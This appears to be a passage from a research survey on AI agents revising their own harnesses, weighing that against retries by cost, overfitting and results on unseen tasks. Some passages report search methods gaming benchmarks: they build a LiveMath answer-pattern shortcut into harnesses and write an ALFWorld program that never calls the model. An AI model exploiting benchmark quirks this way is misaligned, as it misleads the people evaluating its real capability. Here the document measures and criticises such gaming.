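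The order of the methods also depends on the budget. When Wang and colleagues doubled it to ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, per-task revision solved 94.4% of the tasks at least once with tests, compared with 93.1% for sequential refinement and 88.7% for parallel sampling. They consider this lead within the variation between runs. Harness evolution was again last, at 86.5%. These budgets exclude the cost of the revisions, which Wang and colleagues describe as small. Including it would count against revision.

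The edits were mostly sensible, but many recorded a fix for a single task. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and kept using the wrong procedure. After per-task revision, the prompt contained the right procedure along with facts about that dataset, and the next attempt passed. Such an edit helps only if the same task comes up again. Some hard tasks stayed unsolved with every harness.

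To find out whether a revised harness helps on new tasks, Wang and colleagues ran harness evolution on 45 of the tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% with both the original harness and the revised one. Claude gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. This is good evidence against a large gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out an improvement of a few points.

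### Games in which harness revision won

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for harness revision to improve results. The models already solve most of its tasks, the remaining failures may require better reasoning, and a shell with a short prompt is enough for most other tasks. So they also tried long games, which are hard, have unfamiliar rules, and give detailed feedback during play. For the games, they compared sequential refinement with per-task revision, because the goal was to do well in each game rather than to find one harness for all of them.

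The first set was the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, scored by how few actions the agent needs compared with a human. The starting harness was VISTA with its memory features switched off. Other researchers had built VISTA for visual games like these.

| What the agent could revise while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
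| Its notes, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full version improved on the fixed harness by about 80% with either model. Most of the revisions the agents used were small programs for examining the screen. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had misread the symbols it needed to match, and it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 actions. On average, Claude wrote about 11 tools per game and GPT-5.6 Terra about 20, and both ran each tool around ten times.

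The budgets were equal only in game actions, which were limited to 2,000. Writing and running tools did not count towards that limit, and agents with the full version performed 169 or 260 operations on their harness per game, depending on the model. These operations would have used tokens. The gain is real if game actions are the scarce resource, but it might be smaller if token use were also equal.

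The second set consisted of five simulators from EdgeBench, including dungeon games and a theme park. Each run lasted a fixed 12 hours and started from Claude Code or Codex. Per-task revision raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall, but lowered the score in three of the ten pairings of model and game. Neither experiment tested whether a harness revised in one game helps in another.

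### Splitting a gain into its sources

Counting attempts doesn't show what a revised harness does differently, so Ding, Lu and colleagues examined the finished harnesses in *Harness-Delta Attribution* (October 2026). Their method divides the gain in score into parts due to overfitting and extra computation, and a remainder that may be real improvement.

Let $S(H_0)$ be the original harness's score on the search tasks and $S(\hat H)$ the revised one's. The method needs two more harnesses for comparison. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original harness with as much computation per task as the revised one uses. If the revised harness makes ten model calls for each call in the original, for instance, the original gets ten tries and a vote. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the revised harness without any shortcuts that exploit a quirk of the benchmark. An AI agent proposes both, and a person reviews them.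 The three parts of the gain are then

$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}), \quad T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0), \quad G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}),$$

where $O$ is overfitting, $T$ is extra computation and $G$ is the remainder. They add up to the whole gain. Since the review may miss some shortcuts, $O$ is a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ an upper bound on real improvement. The computation in $T$ is what the finished harness uses on each task, and the cost of the search doesn't enter into it.

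LiveMath is a set of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this option is the right answer every time. Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, a method that edits only a written skill, all found this shortcut and built it into the harness. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, Meta-Harness raised the score by 51.4 points, or 18 questions. By the reported shares, 14 of those 18 depended on the shortcut, two came from extra computation, and two were attributed to neither.

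Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, and found a statistically significant gain in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The next table shows their average results for each benchmark. One of the benchmarks, CREATE, rewards long and varied lists of ideas.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting, % | Extra computation, % | Remainder, % |
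|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The overall figure of 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, whose tasks follow a fixed pattern. The method detected hardly any overfitting on real software bugs.

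The remainder can include luck as well as improvement, because the method has no separate category for luck. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses with a remainder of 100% did worse than the original on new tasks. Their gains on the 48 search tasks were only four and six tasks, and some of that was probably luck.

Testing on new tasks can miss overfitting too. For the smallest model on ALFWorld, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program that lists where objects are usually found and how to heat, cool or clean them. It solved every search task and 93.3% of the new ones, because the new tasks came from the same simulator. Such a program might suit someone who only needed to operate that simulator, so whether it counts as overfitting depends on what the harness is for. But because the program never calls the language model, its score is no evidence of whether the model has become a better agent.

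### Spreading the cost of the search

The main reply to comparisons at equal cost is that retries use extra tokens on every task, whereas a developer can run a harness search once and reuse the result many times. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes another system for revising harnesses, makes this argument with figures from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The search used 107.8 million tokens, and the revised harness then saved about 83,000 tokens per task, so the savings would equal the tokens used in the search after about 1,300 tasks.

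*AgentEvolver* (2026) gives the general formula. If a task costs $c_0$ before the change and $c_1$ after it, and the change cost $C$ to develop, the net saving after $n$ tasks is

$$n(c_0 - c_1) - C.$$

This assumes that the results are equally good before and after. If they aren't, the calculation also needs a value $v$ for a solved task. Let $s_0$ and $c_0$ be the success rate and cost per task with retries, and $s_1$ and $c_1$ those with the revised harness. The search then breaks even after

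$$n^* = \frac{C}{v(s_1 - s_0) - (c_1 - c_0)}$$

tasks, provided that the denominator is positive.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attempt with the original harness costs \$0.50. Making two attempts and paying a model \$0.10 to choose between them costs \$1.10 in total and solves 68% of tasks. A \$900 search produces a harness that makes one attempt for \$0.60. A solved task is worth \$10.

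| Success rate of the revised harness on new tasks (invented) | Advantage over retries per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | \$0.50 | 1,800 |
| 64% | \$0.10 | 9,000 |
| 60% | −\$0.30 | Never |

In the first row, a company with 10,000 tasks would come out \$4,100 ahead, and one that replaced the harness after 1,000 tasks would lose \$400. The success rate on new tasks matters more than the number of tasks. A drop from 68% to 64% multiplies the break-even point by five, and below 63% the search never recovers its cost. Wang and colleagues' result on new Terminal-Bench tasks would belong in the last row, since their search did not improve the harness.

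Actual costs vary just as widely. *Beneath the Surface*, by a different Wang and colleagues, tested four existing methods at about \$720 to \$2,370 per search. The clearest success was AHE on banking customer-service tasks. With the revised harness, the agent solved 56.7% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, while the original needed eight attempts to reach 54.6%. Four attempts with the new harness cost about \$3.55 per task and eight with the old one \$6.20, so the savings would cover the \$1,235 search cost after roughly 470 tasks. That estimate is generous, because 70 of the 97 tasks had guided the search and a user needs a reliable check to know which attempt succeeded.

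Revised harnesses often cost more per task. Of the 16 harnesses in those experiments, 11 made single attempts more reliable, and 8 of those 11 cost more per attempt. In *HarnessX*, the revised harness for ALFWorld improved accuracy but used about 60% more tokens per task. The paper's GAIA figures were measured on the same tasks used in the search, and an earlier search on GAIA used 143.7 million tokens without any gain. However, the gated harness in the SWE-bench Lite experiment raised accuracy and lowered cost.

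The number of later tasks depends partly on how long the harness stays useful, and developers often switch to a new model within months. *MESH-Harness* (2026) reports that its harnesses for text tasks stayed 4.4 to 5.7 points ahead of those from Meta-Harness when other models ran them without a new search. Reusing a harness this way avoids nearly all the expense, since searching and testing together cost \$166.61 in those experiments and testing alone cost \$1.98.

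### Results on unseen tasks

The reply about reuse holds only if revised harnesses work on tasks that were not used in the search. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) provides some of the best evidence that they do. Its system, HarnessCompass, searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and left the other 450 for the final test. The system rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. It also has the agent report where the harness hindered it, once before learning whether the attempt passed and once afterwards, and keeps only the reports that the trace supports. It revises code and written guidance separately, then merges the useful edits.

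| Harness, with GPT-5.4 | 50 search tasks, % solved | 450 unseen tasks, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with only a shell | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| HarnessCompass, with only the ban on task-specific edits | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| The same, with the agent's reports | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0 | 60.4 |

The gain of 8.8 points on unseen tasks is about 40 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. Most of it appeared as soon as Zhang and colleagues banned task-specific edits. The agent's reports, in which it reflects on the harness, raised the score on the search tasks. On the unseen tasks they lowered it by 2.6 points, which could be chance, until Zhang and colleagues added the separate revision and merging. Without any further search, the finished harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the unseen tasks.

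This result conflicts less with the Terminal-Bench result than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, while Wang and colleagues set it high, and a model that reasons less may have more to gain from a better harness. AHE itself gained 3.1 points on the unseen software tasks and nothing on the unseen terminal tasks. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues did not compare HarnessCompass with retries, so their experiment shows that the improvement carries over, but not whether retries at equal cost would have achieved as much.

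*Object-Oriented Harness* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, October 2026) compares harness revision with retries at equal cost. Its system builds a family of harnesses for different kinds of task. For each new task, it makes a first attempt with the original harness, and a model then either keeps that result or picks a specialised harness for a second attempt. All methods were tested with Gemini 3.5 Flash on unseen tasks, and none could use the graders' verdicts. The scores below are partial credit for business workflows (AutomationBench) and office files (Workspace-Bench), and the percentage of tasks solved for tool use (Toolathlon-GYM).

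| Method | AutomationBench | Workspace-Bench | Toolathlon-GYM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 61.6 | 25.5 | 31.2 |
| Best of two attempts | 61.5 | 32.5 | 31.6 |
| Best of five attempts | 60.2 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Sequential refinement, two attempts | 59.3 | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 63.9 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| AHE | 64.2 | 38.4 | 36.2 |
| Object-Oriented Harness | 77.4 | 39.5 | 37.5 |

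On business workflows, retries brought no improvement, while the specialised harnesses gained almost 16 points. On office files, five attempts came within 2 points of the best harness, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Meta-Harness and AHE, which produce one harness for all tasks, gained under 3 points on the workflows, so much of the benefit seems to come from matching the harness to the kind of task. Li and colleagues did not include the cost of the search in these comparisons, which test only whether a finished harness beats a few retries. A developer would still need the break-even calculation to decide whether the search is worth its cost.

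Other work from the same months suggests that the gain depends on how much the tasks need from a harness. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 16.6 points on 448 separate tasks, but these were selected because their scores respond to harness quality. The best overall performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained 32.8 points on search tasks and 3.2 on office work. Using more tasks to search for a harness does not reliably make the result more general either. In *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026), AHE reached 63.0% when it used 80 tasks for the search and only 57.7% when it used 200. *RRSI* (2026) reports better results on unseen tasks, at a lower running cost, when the search restricts both which edits a model proposes and which ones it keeps.

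The results also depend on which model revises the harness. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had four models each rewrite the harness they were running in, starting from 49 lines of code and without testing whether an edit helped. On unseen tasks from the five benchmarks used in the search, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points and matched Claude Code and Codex. On five other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, where the original harness kept crashing because it did not limit the length of search results. Shortening them raised the score from 34% to 90%, and identical retries would be unlikely to match that, however many were run.

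GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, ended 9.2 points below where it started. It had added compaction that could delete everything except the standing instructions and the task description. In tasks where a user makes requests during the run, those requests were lost, as the user's ban was in the `load` example, and the agent searched for something to do until time ran out. Luna read the traces of these longer runs, concluded that the agent was repeating itself, and over the next three rounds cut the history kept after compaction from 480,000 characters to 48,000.
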